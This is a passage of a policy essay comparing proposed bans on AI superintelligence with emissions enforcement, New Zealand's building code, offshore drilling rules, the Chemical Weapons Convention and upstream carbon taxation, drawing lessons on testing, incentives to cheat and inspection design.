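The harm from vehicle emissions accumulates over time, so late enforcement can still prevent some of it. If a fleet of illegal cars would run for 14 years and emit the same amount each year, a regulator who discovers the problem after seven years can still prevent half the pollution. The EPA expected the 1998 truck settlement, which also imposed stricter limits on new engines, to prevent 75 million tons of NOx by 2025. Enforcement came too late for the people the pollution had already killed, but each further year of it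 protected others.

If a superintelligence caused a catastrophe soon after its developers finished it, a discovery seven years later would come too late to prevent it. But someone who expects the harm to develop over years, as companies and governments hand over more decisions to the system, can reasonably expect a late discovery to be useful, provided people can still switch the system off.

Under a ban on superintelligence, a developer would find it hard to train a better model while keeping it legal. A car engineer can measure the exhaust, change a setting and measure again. An AI developer cannot choose a model's level of general ability in advance with the same confidence, and may learn that it exceeds the legal limit only after training it. The developer can still comply by not training the next model, and in that sense the ban is easier to obey than an emissions limit.

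Under American law, manufacturers that cannot comply in time may also be able to pay a nonconformance penalty and keep selling engines that exceed the limit. In July 2026 the EPA proposed such penalties for truck engines starting with the 2027 model year, along with changes to the rules. The California Attorney General (2026), together with other states and cities, objected that the proposal would increase emissions. A fee makes some sense for pollution, since a slightly dirtier engine does slightly more harm, but allowing developers to build a superintelligence for a fee would defeat the purpose of banning it.

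The truck-engine makers' $83.4 million penalty came to about $64 an engine, and their total bill of more than $1 billion came to about $770 an engine. Volkswagen paid far more per car, which could deter other manufacturers. But the threat of later punishment, like liability, does little to deter a company that would be destroyed by the catastrophe it caused. A state can still punish violations that do not end in disaster, such as an illegal training run that its inspectors interrupt.

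### When the forbidden thing is the product

Even with a perfect test, an AI regulator would face a stronger motive for cheating than an emissions regulator does. Exhaust, like sulphur dioxide, is a by-product that customers don't pay for, while greater ability is what an AI developer is trying to sell. Carmakers resist emission limits because cleaner exhaust requires more equipment or reduces fuel economy, and the most they can gain by cheating is roughly the cost of complying. A developer who breaks a limit on ability gains whatever customers will pay for the additional ability.

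The size of the gain determines how severe a penalty has to be. For a company that cares only about money, cheating doesn't pay if

penalty × chance of being caught > gain from cheating

Suppose a carmaker could save $500 a car by leaving emission controls off 100,000 cars, for a total of $50 million. If it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $250 million to deter it, or $2,500 a car, which is well within the legal maximum. Suppose also that an AI developer expects an illegal model to bring in an extra $50 billion. With the same chance of being caught, the penalty must exceed $250 billion, which few companies could pay. These figures are invented, but they show why a fine that deters a carmaker might not deter an AI company. Deterrence would have to rely more on prison sentences for executives or a much higher chance of detection.

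The truck engines fall between these two cases. Truck owners didn't want NOx, but they wanted to save fuel, and the engine settings that saved fuel also produced NOx. This gave manufacturers a commercial reason to pollute beyond saving the price of a filter. The connection is closer with AI, because customers are buying the same quantity that the law limits.

Violations of a limit on AI capability would also be harder to remedy than violations of an emissions limit. Volkswagen could modify many of its cars, and their owners could keep driving them. An AI developer that reduced a model's general ability to a legal level would take away part of what its customers paid for. The developer would therefore have more reason than a carmaker to contest the finding, and its customers would have more reason to side with it.

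Small errors in the test also matter more for AI. In the laboratory, the two Volkswagens emitted about half the permitted NOx or less. Carmakers can often leave a margin like that because buyers don't penalise them for it. An AI developer that builds as close to the limit as it can has no such margin, so a slight underestimate is enough to let an illegal model pass.

However, competitors could help a regulator by reporting each other. Mercedes-Benz reported a competitor's engine to the EPA, and John Deere told the agency about similar software in other companies' engines. An AI company that respected a limit would have at least as strong a motive to expose a rival that did not. But a manufacturer can examine a competitor's engine, while an AI company may know nothing about a rival's unreleased model unless one of the rival's employees talks.

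Some abilities are also more like by-products than others. A hospital that buys an AI system to read scans does not need it to break into computer networks. If a developer could remove that skill without making the system worse at reading scans, the skill would be a by-product, like exhaust, and an ordinary performance standard might work quite well. But superintelligence is defined by general ability, which cannot be separated from the product in the same way.

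### Lower limits, checked during training

Supporters of the emissions model can therefore answer many of these objections by setting the limit well short of superintelligence. The law could limit particular abilities, such as breaking into a secure network without human help or carrying out the research needed to build a more capable successor. Developers would have to test for these abilities at intervals during training and stop training when a model reached a limit. AI companies already test their models for some abilities of this kind.

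For this to work, the limit must leave enough room for error. The condition is

limit + largest gain between tests + largest underestimate by a test < dangerous level

Suppose regulators score an ability from 0 to 100, believe a model becomes dangerous at 80, and set the limit at 40. A model gains at most 15 points between tests, and a test underestimates its true score by at most 10. In the worst case, a model with a true score just under 50 scores just under 40 on the test, then gains another 15 points before the next one. The developer then stops at a true score of about 65, which is 15 points below the danger level. If better training methods raised the largest gain to 35 points, the same model could reach 85 before the next test. The regulators would have to lower the limit or require more frequent tests.

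A scheme like this can measure each ability separately, so nobody has to reduce intelligence to one number. It also gives inspectors many chances to test. They get a positive result while the model is still below the dangerous level, when courts can still impose penalties. Developers have a practical way to comply because they save copies of a model during training and can return to one from before it crossed the limit. The certificate would have to cover the next stage of training as well as the sale, because a dangerous model might do harm before its developer sold it.

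The history of vehicle regulation suggests that officials should vary such tests, use some that developers have not seen, and let outsiders check the results under realistic conditions. Officials will also need time to learn. A former California official told He and Jin that it took four to five years to train staff to assess the diagnostic software in cars, and an AI regulator would start with fewer experts and a faster-moving technology.

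Developers would still have a commercial motive to cross a lower limit. A model that could do AI research would be extremely valuable to its developer even if it were never sold, because the developer could use it to build the next one. Regulators would also still need to determine where the dangerous level lies. Scientists can study the health of people who have breathed different amounts of NOx, and regulators can revise the limit as evidence accumulates. But a regulator who put the dangerous level of AI research ability at 80, when it was 60, would have allowed a model to reach 65 in the example above, and might not get the chance to correct the figure.

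## New Zealand's building code and other rules against delayed or rare harm

When harm is delayed or rare, regulators have little evidence of whether their rules work until it is too late to prevent the harm. A house can leak inside its walls for years before anyone notices, and an oil rig can run for decades before it explodes. By contrast, regulators can measure exhaust as soon as an engine starts.

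New Zealand's leaky homes are a well-known case of delayed harm. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) notes that many people regard them as a "canonical example of how not to implement performance-based regulation".

### A code that let builders choose

New Zealand used to tell builders which materials and methods to use. On 1 January 1993 it brought in a national code that instead set out what a building had to achieve. Brent Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* traces the change to complaints about heavy-handed regulation in the late 1970s and to the government's hope that more freedom would make the industry more efficient and inventive. Builders could still follow an officially approved method, or they could propose an "alternative solution" if tests, expert advice or a comparison with approved methods showed that it met the code.

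From the mid-1990s many buyers wanted Mediterranean-style houses, with plastered walls, balconies and no eaves. Builders covered the timber frames with materials such as fibre cement or plaster-coated polystyrene, often without leaving a drainage gap behind the cladding. New Zealand's wind drives heavy rain into cracks and joints, so water got behind the cladding, could not get out, and rotted the frames. The rot was worse in untreated timber, which builders often used from 1995. The NZ Herald quoted official investigators who had seen large parts of a frame rot within two years of construction.

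Eaves keep rain off a wall, a drainage gap lets out the water that gets in, and treated timber resists rot. A house could probably do without one of these, but many houses lacked all three.

The people approving these houses had little to judge them against. According to an opinion article in the trade magazine Building Today, the approved method for outside walls was meant for simple buildings, barely covered three types of cladding and gave no useful guidance on windows. The article also claims that no leaky building complied with the code, so the code already forbade these houses and builders broke it. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002), the first official inquiry, also faulted the guidance and called for more prescriptive approved methods and a formal system for appraising products.

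The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were leaky. Its consensus figure was 42,000 homes, at a cost of NZ$11.3 billion. Building Today's *Weathertightness* reports that an expert panel put the damage at 89,000 homes and almost $23 billion, though PricewaterhouseCoopers called that number of homes "the extreme view". The economist Brian Easton's *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* mentions estimates of up to $33 billion, or 18 per cent of a year's GDP. The highest assumes 110,000 homes at $300,000 each.

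Layton argues that the new code may still have benefited the country. The $11.3 billion is in 2008 prices and includes repairs due many years later at their full value, as well as leaks that would have happened under the old rules. After correcting for these and some smaller items, he puts the cost at $1.43 billion in 1991 terms. Builders put up $77.44 billion of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so a productivity gain of about 1.8 per cent would have covered that cost. But he appears to discount the cost of the repairs and not the value of the buildings. Discounting both at his rate of 8 per cent raises the necessary gain to more than 3 per cent. He also leaves out illness and distress, which are hard to quantify, and does not measure the productivity gain.

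### Who was supposed to check

Peter May (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*, blames the system of approval more than the performance standard. The Building Act 1991 ended the councils' monopoly on approving buildings by letting owners hire private certifiers, whose decisions the councils had to accept. The Act did not specify any inspections during construction. Developers could build where the council was lenient, and then choose between the council and a private certifier. May describes the result as a race to the bottom. Many certifiers were poorly trained, and the new national agency, the Building Industry Authority, did not vet them adequately.

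Responsibility was just as unclear on site. Hunn and colleagues found that a large project could have more than 50 subcontractors, whom the main contractor often hardly knew. Layton reports that a 2009 government review found that many designers thought meeting the code was the builder's job, and many builders thought it was the job of whoever approved the building.

Information about the leaks also spread slowly. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback from the local authorities that ran the system. Symptoms began to appear in the mid-1990s, but the Building Industry Authority did not tell the responsible minister until April 2002. Its chairman later apologised, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*, although the minister accepted that any earlier information would have been anecdotal.

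By then many of the firms responsible could not pay. Several large Auckland builders went into receivership, and insurers stopped covering certifiers, who could not legally work without insurance. Under New Zealand law, each negligent party may have to pay the shares of those that cannot. If a builder, a designer and a council each owe $100,000 and the first two are bankrupt, the council must pay all $300,000. Councils can raise money from local property owners, so they were often the only party left that could pay. In 2011 Parliament set up a scheme in which central government and participating councils each paid a quarter of approved repair costs. Owners who joined gave up the right to sue central government or the participating council.

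May doubts that the old rules would have prevented the leaks. Similar walls leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. Vancouver responded with a moratorium on that kind of cladding until Canada updated its code. May still thinks New Zealand's old system would very likely have caught the problem before it became a crisis, though nobody can test that. Hunn and colleagues found that companies building standard houses with tried and tested details generally avoided the leaks. This suggests the danger came from using new methods on a large scale before anyone knew how they would perform in local weather.

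Neither the Hunn inquiry nor a later parliamentary one recommended returning to the old rules. Peter Mumford's *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* (2010) describes the system that replaced the failed one in 2004 as still performance-based but more conservative. Councils now needed accreditation, which involved assessing their competence, resources and procedures. Sixty-nine councils had it by 2011, but no private organisation did. Hunn and colleagues had also advised that, in high-risk areas, the approved methods should for the time being exclude walls that rely entirely on an outer seal. A builder who wanted such a wall would then have to justify it as an alternative solution.

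### How little a clean record proves

Leaks were delayed but common, so investigators could eventually count them, but disasters on oil rigs are so rare that a regulator may never have enough to count. The National Academies committee on which Coglianese sat discusses Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing millions of barrels of oil. Until then, many observers had thought American offshore regulation was working well. Weeks earlier, President Obama had said that technology had made drilling significantly safer.

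Suppose that a company claims its plant will have a major accident less than once in 1,000 years on average. If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of having none in *T* years is e^(−rT). A clean record supports the claim only if a more dangerous plant would probably have had an accident by now. If we accept a 5 per cent chance of being misled, we need

e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln 20 ÷ r ≈ 3 ÷ r

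For a rate of one in 1,000 years, that is about 3,000 years without an accident.

| Claimed rate per plant | Accident-free years needed with one plant | With 100 identical plants |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 years | 30 | 0.3 |
| Below 1 in 100 years | 300 | 3 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 years | 3,000 | 30 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 years | 30,000 | 300 |

Pooling the records of many plants shortens the wait, but only if the plants are alike and do not change. Offshore rigs had become more varied and complex as companies drilled deeper, so the older rigs' records were a weak guide to the newer ones. The public also bears the combined risk of all the plants. If 100 plants each have an accident once in 1,000 years, an accident will happen somewhere about every ten years.

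A record without accidents is also poor evidence that a reform has worked. Suppose that a reform either halved an industry's accident rate, from one in 50 years to one in 100, or did nothing, and that the regulator thinks the two equally likely. The chance of a decade without an accident is 90 per cent if the reform worked and 82 per cent if it did not, so such a decade should raise the regulator's confidence that the reform worked only from 50 per cent to about 52.5 per cent. An accident during the decade should lower it to about 34 per cent. The National Academies committee warns against both trusting a bad set of rules because nothing has happened yet and condemning a good one after a single disaster.

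Near misses are more frequent than disasters, so regulators can learn more from them. The committee recommends collecting data on near misses but cautions that they may not be related closely enough to major accidents to be the basis for a legal limit. A limit on the risk of disaster would also require officials to say how many deaths they would tolerate. In a survey that May cites, only 20 per cent of officials involved in writing building codes were comfortable giving a number.

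### Required equipment and required plans

Because regulators can rarely enforce a maximum rate of disasters, they mostly regulate what firms do. Some dangers are well understood and common to most firms, and a regulator can address these by requiring a particular valve or grade of steel. Others arise when ordinary faults combine. The committee relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that small failures constantly occur in complex systems and occasionally combine to defeat the safety devices. These combinations differ from site to site and no regulator can list them all, so regulators also use management-based rules, which require firms to look for the dangers themselves.

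After Deepwater Horizon, American regulators required every offshore operator to identify its risks, plan how to control them and keep records showing that it had done so. They had proposed such a rule in 2006 but completed it only in October 2010, six months after the explosion. Pipeline regulators had added a similar requirement about a decade earlier, after a series of major failures. These rules supplement equipment rules. Coglianese reported in 2019 that the North Sea and the United States had a similar density of rules, despite differences in emphasis.

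Management-based rules are hard to evaluate because the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. The committee expects constant attention to risk to make catastrophes less likely but concedes that this may be impossible to prove. It also reports a concern that operators will comply only superficially. A firm can write a plan, hold the required meetings and file the records without making anything safer, and an inspector who looks only at the paperwork will find nothing wrong. Equipment rules can have a similar effect. Critics of the earlier offshore rules thought those rules had encouraged operators to do only what was on a checklist.

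American meat plants must also plan against their own hazards, but many inspectors lacked the training in microbiology to assess a plan, and there was confusion over whether they were supposed to approve plans or only verify that plants followed them. May reports that inspectors failed to act against a ConAgra beef plant that had repeated problems from January 2001. In summer 2002 the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an *E. coli* outbreak. Plants did their own *E. coli* tests, and inspectors mainly checked that the testing took place. For salmonella, by contrast, government laboratories tested samples against an enforceable limit.

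The old inspections were not necessarily better. In 1993, when inspectors still relied on sight and smell, an *E. coli* outbreak killed four children and made about 400 other people ill. But the salmonella limit gave inspectors some evidence that did not depend on a company's own paperwork. AI companies' safety frameworks also need outside evidence, because they are largely management-based rules that the companies wrote for themselves.

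### When a breach becomes visible late

While a breach stays hidden, people keep repeating it. If builders put up the 42,000 leaky homes at an even rate over 13 years, as Layton assumes for simplicity, each year of delay added about 3,200 homes and $870 million in costs. New Zealand could have limited the damage by first allowing the new walls on only a small number of houses. A similar limit on new AI systems would need to apply before release, because a developer can give millions of people access to a model far faster than a builder can put up houses.

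Delay also strengthens the case for regulating inputs. An inspector can see whether a wall has a drainage gap before the builder closes the wall, but needs years of rain to find out whether it keeps water out. Likewise, a regulator could check how much computing power a developer is using during training, while a dangerous ability that the model seldom displays might go unnoticed long after release. But the regulator has to choose the right input. Vancouver's building code was more prescriptive than New Zealand's and still did not prevent leaks.

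Penalties and damages are less useful when the harm appears late, because the firm responsible may no longer exist. A legislature could require developers to set money aside before they start or to carry insurance, but insurers may withdraw, as they did from New Zealand's certifiers.

An AI developer might offer a long record of safe operation as evidence that its model is harmless. But a million copies of a model running for a year don't provide a million years of independent experience, because the copies share the same flaws. A situation that would make one copy dangerous could make all of them dangerous at once, and if it never arose during that year, the record is little help in predicting what they would do in it. When the developer releases a new model, much of the old record stops being relevant, as oil companies' records did when they moved into deeper water.

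## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban by purpose with lists of chemicals

A regulator who checks inputs has to list which ones to check, and the list will omit any input its writers didn't think of. The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, deals with this by keeping its ban separate from its lists of chemicals. The ban covers every toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. The lists, called schedules, name particular chemicals whose makers must report to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

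### When a chemical is a weapon

Members of the treaty promise never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep or use chemical weapons, so a state can break it long before anyone is hurt. The scope of the ban depends largely on the definition of a chemical weapon in Article II, which the OPCW publishes in full. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, regardless of where it comes from or how it is produced. A precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in producing a toxic chemical.

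Toxic chemicals and precursors both count as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, their types and quantities must be consistent with those purposes. There are four permitted purposes:

- peaceful ones, such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel
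- law enforcement, including riot control

Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons, explains that toxic chemicals are prohibited by default and exempt only if the owner's purpose is on the permitted list. Article II also counts munitions and equipment as chemical weapons if they are specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, so an empty shell built to spread nerve gas is illegal even if its owner has no nerve gas.

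Chlorine shows how the test works, because waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water and armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. A town that consumes 10 million litres of water a day and adds 2 milligrams of chlorine to each litre needs 20 kilograms of chlorine a day, or 1.8 tonnes for three months. The table compares this invented town's waterworks with two other invented holders of chlorine.

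| Question | Waterworks with 1.8 tonnes | Air force loading two cylinders onto a helicopter to attack a town | Army depot with 100 tonnes, supposedly for the same town's water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a toxic chemical? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the intended purpose permitted? | Yes | No | Yes, if the claim is true |
| Do the type and quantity fit that purpose? | Yes, a three-month supply | The question does not arise | No, it would last almost 14 years |
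| Is it a chemical weapon? | No | Yes | Yes |

An inspector can test a depot commander's claim of a peaceful purpose by comparing the stock with the amount that purpose needs. The depot holds too much for any peaceful purpose its commander might claim, so the inspector does not have to establish the commander's intention, which nobody can inspect.

The general purpose criterion is an outcome-based prohibition, since it forbids weapons whatever chemicals go into them. It is an odd one, though, because a cylinder of chlorine can become illegal without any physical change if its owner's plans change. Compliance with an exhaust limit, by contrast, depends only on how much the car emits, whatever the driver's reasons.

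### What the schedules add

The treaty has three schedules of chemicals to help inspectors decide where to start, since they cannot visit every building that contains a toxic chemical. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* gives the criteria for each schedule and states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An unlisted chemical is still a weapon if it fails the test in Article II.

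The schedules rank chemicals by danger and usefulness. A chemical belongs on Schedule 1 if it has been a weapon, or has a high potential to become one, and has little or no peaceful use. Drafters may also list a chemical for its structure alone, if it closely resembles a listed one and they can expect it to behave similarly. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in large quantities, including phosgene, an old war gas that is also used to make plastics.

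The next table gives quantities per year. They come from the treaty text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, and, for unlisted chemicals, from the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

| Category | Examples | A site must declare its activity above | Inspectors may visit routinely above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 grams for research or medicine | The same level |
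| Schedule 2 | The incapacitating agent BZ, and various precursors | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes at a site, or 30 tonnes at one plant if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

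The treaty also sets fixed limits for Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine or protection, and must make most of what it needs at a single small facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres. The vessel limit is an input-based rule within an outcome-based treaty, and inspectors can check it by measuring the vessels. Nuclear inspectors also work with set quantities of fissile material.

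These thresholds mark roughly the point at which a site is worth monitoring, given how many sites there are and what else they do. Smaller amounts can still be dangerous, and far less than 100 grams of a nerve agent can kill a person.

Plants that make unlisted organic chemicals are inspected for a different reason. The chemicals may be harmless, but the UK government (2016) explains in its guidance for industry that the plants can often make other things too. Inspectors visit mainly to confirm that the plant is doing what its owner declared and is not making any Schedule 1 chemical. A computer helps to pick the sites at random, giving some weight to geography and to what inspectors already know about each one.

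Such visits are rare. The treaty caps the number that a country can receive in a year for Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals together:

maximum inspections = 3 + 5% of declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower

A country with 100 declared sites can receive up to eight inspections a year, and a country with 1,000 can receive up to 20. At those rates, if visits were spread evenly, each site would be inspected once every 12.5 years in the first country and once every 50 years in the second. At a plant for unlisted chemicals, inspectors must give five days' notice and leave after 24 hours unless the government agrees to an extension. In *Maximizing the Security Benefits from the First Review Conference*, Pearson (2002) reported on a workshop of 41 specialists from 16 countries and asked whether 24 hours was enough. He also noted serious logistical problems in practice runs of "challenge inspections",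 which a member can demand when it suspects another of a violation.

The treaty binds governments, so each must pass laws that bind its own companies and citizens, and this has taken a long time. The United States ratified the treaty in April 1997, but its regulations for industry took effect only in December 1999, according to the Federal Register (1999). Twenty years later, OPCW (2019) found that only 58 per cent of members had fully legislated for inspectors' access to facilities. Pearson had warned that countries without a domestic version of the general purpose criterion could become safe havens for people supplying chemicals to terrorists.

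### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, under Western pressure over alleged gas attacks, and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations. Chlorine is not on any of the treaty's schedules of chemicals. The Trench gives two reasons: the world uses more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, far too much for any inspection scheme to monitor, and the negotiators didn't believe anyone would use it as a weapon again.

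Chlorine is not on the Convention's lists, but using it as a weapon still violates the ban. On 7 April 2018, at least one Syrian military helicopter dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma. The gas killed 43 people whom investigators could name. OPCW (2023) concluded that there were reasonable grounds to hold the Syrian air force responsible. According to Rozei (2023), this was the fifth case in which international investigators had confirmed Syrian use of chemical weapons.

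However, the finding came almost five years after the attack. The schedules could not have helped, since chlorine is not listed and no inspector was counting Syria's supply, but listing it would probably not have made much difference. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* summarises UN and OPCW investigations that found Syria also used sarin, which is on Schedule 1. Syria and Russia denied the findings at the time. The problem was access to sites, and Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the OPCW came to suspect Syria had about 100 more than it had declared.

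In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time it had imposed that penalty on a member. Bashar al-Assad fell from power in 2024, and his successors opened undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and in July it restored Syria's voting rights. In August its teams confirmed the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had verified the destruction of declared weapons in Syria, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), an Arabic-language newspaper.

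### Novichok agents and police gases

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok family of nerve agents in secret before the treaty existed, and the original schedules omitted them. Pearson wrote in 2002 that the ban covered them anyway, contrary to what some people thought, because the definitions in Article II cover any toxic chemical and the schedules "never could be" comprehensive.

In March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. In November 2019 members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, along with a group of carbamates, another class of toxic chemical. The change took effect on 7 June 2020 and was the first to the annex since the treaty entered into force, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The new entries mostly describe families of chemicals, so a chemist cannot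 evade them by slightly altering a molecule. Even so, a law that banned only listed chemicals would have left Novichok agents legal for the treaty's first 23 years.

The omission of Novichok agents still mattered, because inspectors who take samples at an industrial plant look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, and no Novichok agent was scheduled until 2020. A state was required to declare any factory that made such an agent as a weapon, since Article II's definition of a weapons factory covers unlisted chemicals that have no substantial permitted use. But a government that wants a secret weapon is unlikely to declare the factory that makes it.

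The procedure causes part of the delay. Once a member proposes a change to the schedules, the OPCW's Executive Council has up to 90 days to make a recommendation. Members then have 90 days to object, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after they receive notice of it. The process takes about 360 days if nobody objects. If someone does, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference of the States Parties, the treaty's full membership. Changing the schedules is still far easier than changing the ban itself. For that, a majority of all members must vote in favour at a conference, with none voting against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change.

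However, no one used that procedure for most of the 23 years, until a public attack led to a proposal. Governments have a reason to hesitate because listing a chemical means publishing its structure, and few people press for the listing of an agent that is still secret.

A list can also weaken the ban it is meant to serve, because people who use it every day may come to treat it as the ban itself, especially when that is in their interest. The Trench observes that Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general purpose criterion, including in its arguments about chlorine. Pearson complained in 2002 of a trend towards narrowing the treaty's scope and wanted members to recognise that Schedule 1 did not define that scope.

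The third case concerned the permitted purposes. Police may use riot-control agents such as tear gas, whose effects wear off soon after exposure ends. Some governments were interested in spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as powerful anaesthetics, to knock people out. At Pearson's workshop in September 2002, participants expressed concern that work on such "non-lethal weapons" could seriously erode the treaty. The next month, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages, and more than 100 hostages died.

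Members took 19 years to settle whether the law enforcement exemption covered this. In December 2021 the Conference of the States Parties decided, by 85 votes to 10, that using these chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with the permitted purpose of law enforcement. Russia voted against the decision. Because the decision ruled out one reading of a permitted purpose instead of adding chemicals to the schedules, it also applies to anaesthetics not yet invented.

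| Case | Did the general ban cover it? | When did members adjust the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine as a weapon | Yes, from 1997 | Never, and they had no need to |
| Novichok agents | Yes, from 1997 | Schedule 1 from June 2020 |
| Aerosolised anaesthetics for police use | Members disagreed | Decision in December 2021 |

### What an AI law could copy

A law on AI could use the same structure. Its main text would ban superintelligence however it is built, and an annex would list specific things that inspectors can find, such as large clusters of chips, training runs above a certain size, or particular abilities shown in tests. The main text would still cover new training methods, just as Article II still covered new nerve agents. A British bill of 2026 has this two-layer design.

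Such a law ought to include a disclaimer like the treaty's, which says that its lists do not define chemical weapons. If a statute contains only a compute threshold, a developer can build a forbidden system with slightly less compute and break no rule. Staying under the threshold is no defence if it only determines whom inspectors visit. The Russian position on chlorine suggests that some companies would still argue that it is, but a court could easily reject the argument.

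The annex would also need a much quicker procedure than the treaty's, which can take a year even when everybody agrees. That is a long time in AI. A legislature could let a regulator add an item at once and require a vote to confirm it within, say, six months, so that delay would not keep the item off the list. The annex could also list items by resemblance. The treaty's Novichok entries mostly cover families of molecules, and an AI annex could similarly cover a family of training methods without naming any model.

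The closest parallel to a data centre may be a plant that makes unlisted organic chemicals. Both are versatile, mostly do legitimate work, and could switch to something forbidden without looking very different from outside. Under the treaty, inspectors confirm what the plant's owner has declared and look for signs of a few prohibited products. Inspectors could check a data centre's declared computing jobs in the same way, but they would have to visit far more often than once in 50 years, because a forbidden training run might take only a few months. Anyone who switched a chemical plant to nerve agents would still have to produce them, put them into munitions and deliver them.

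### Where the comparison fails

The general purpose criterion allows people with harmless aims to use dangerous materials. AI developers say they aim to cure diseases, advance science and sell useful products, and many surely mean it. People who want to ban superintelligence fear a catastrophe even if its developers have the best intentions. An exemption for peaceful purposes is sensible for chlorine, but in a ban on superintelligence it would exempt almost every project the ban was meant to stop.

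The test of types and quantities lets an inspector look past what a developer claims, but only if the permitted purpose has a natural limit. A waterworks needs only so much chlorine, because too much would poison its customers. The test would also work for specialised AI systems. If a supplier can train a model to read hospital scans with 10²² operations, it has no obvious reason to use 10²⁶, which is 10,000 times as many. But a company that says it is building a general assistant can justify any amount of compute, because more compute can make the assistant more capable.

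A legislature could ignore purpose and ban systems above some level of ability, regardless of who builds them or why. Most supporters of a ban seem to want this, but such a law would lack the exemption for permitted purposes that makes the treaty's broad wording practical. The treaty can treat every toxic chemical as a potential weapon because the exemption then excludes nearly all of them. The AI law would have to draw the line by ability alone, and general ability is difficult to measure.

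Another weakness is that AI models lack the fixed identity that chemicals have. Sarin is the same molecule everywhere and always, it has a registry number, and a laboratory can recognise it in a sample. The handbook of declared substances described by India's treaty authority, NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals*, contains 2,236 scheduled chemicals, and each entry will always describe the same substance. The developer of an AI model can train it further, connect it to new tools or use its answers to train a smaller model, and any of these may change what it can do. A list of prohibited models would therefore go out of date almost as soon as a regulator published it. Chips and data centres are more like chemicals in this respect, which is an argument for listing hardware in the annex.

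The treaty's drafters also had experience of the weapons they were banning. Chlorine, phosgene and mustard gas had killed soldiers, and the first criterion for Schedule 1 is that someone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon. Legislators began drafting bans on superintelligence before any existed to study. They can list a precursor only because they expect it to lead to superintelligence, and they may be mistaken about which ones do. The treaty offers some precedent for listing by expectation, but the chemists who drafted it were extrapolating from known poisons to similar molecules, while legislators would have to extrapolate from existing AI systems to one that may work quite differently.

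There is also hardly any demand for large quantities of sarin outside weapons programmes, so the treaty's strictest limits cost industry almost nothing. AI companies, by contrast, would lobby against equally strict limits on their main product and against the inspections.

The purpose criterion would suit narrower prohibitions better. A law could forbid training or adapting an AI system in order to break into other people's computers, except for authorised security testing. Malicious purpose is central to that offence, as it is to chemical warfare, and legitimate testing has limits that an inspector can check. For example, a firm testing security for three clients does not need a system that continuously attacks 10,000 networks.

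## Chokepoints: how many actors each kind of ban must regulate

Chemical weapons inspectors have too many plants to watch closely. Regulators in some other fields have avoided this problem by regulating a chokepoint, a stage of a supply chain that few actors control and most users depend on. Chokepoints are usually upstream, closer to the raw material than to the final user.

### Carbon, refrigerants and bomb material

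A government could tax carbon dioxide by measuring the exhaust of every car and boiler, or by taxing fuel before anyone burns it. Metcalf and Weisbach (2009), in *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, recommend taxing the fuel, because far fewer businesses handle it at that stage. Their counts for the United States date from 2006 to 2008.

| Fuel | Where they would tax it | Where it burns |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | 146 refineries | 247 million registered vehicles, and millions of other users |
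| Coal | 1,438 mines | 1,470 generating units, and some factories |
| Natural gas | The 500 largest well operators, or 530 large processing plants | Homes, factories and power stations |

The refineries, mines and well operators total 2,084 taxpayers, not counting importers. According to *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, a tax on fewer than 3,000 businesses could cover about 80 per cent of American emissions.

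This works because a fuel's carbon content fixes its emissions, so the tax collector doesn't need to know who burns it. There are exceptions, such as oil that becomes tar and never burns, but a refinery can pay a separate rate on each product and nothing on tar.

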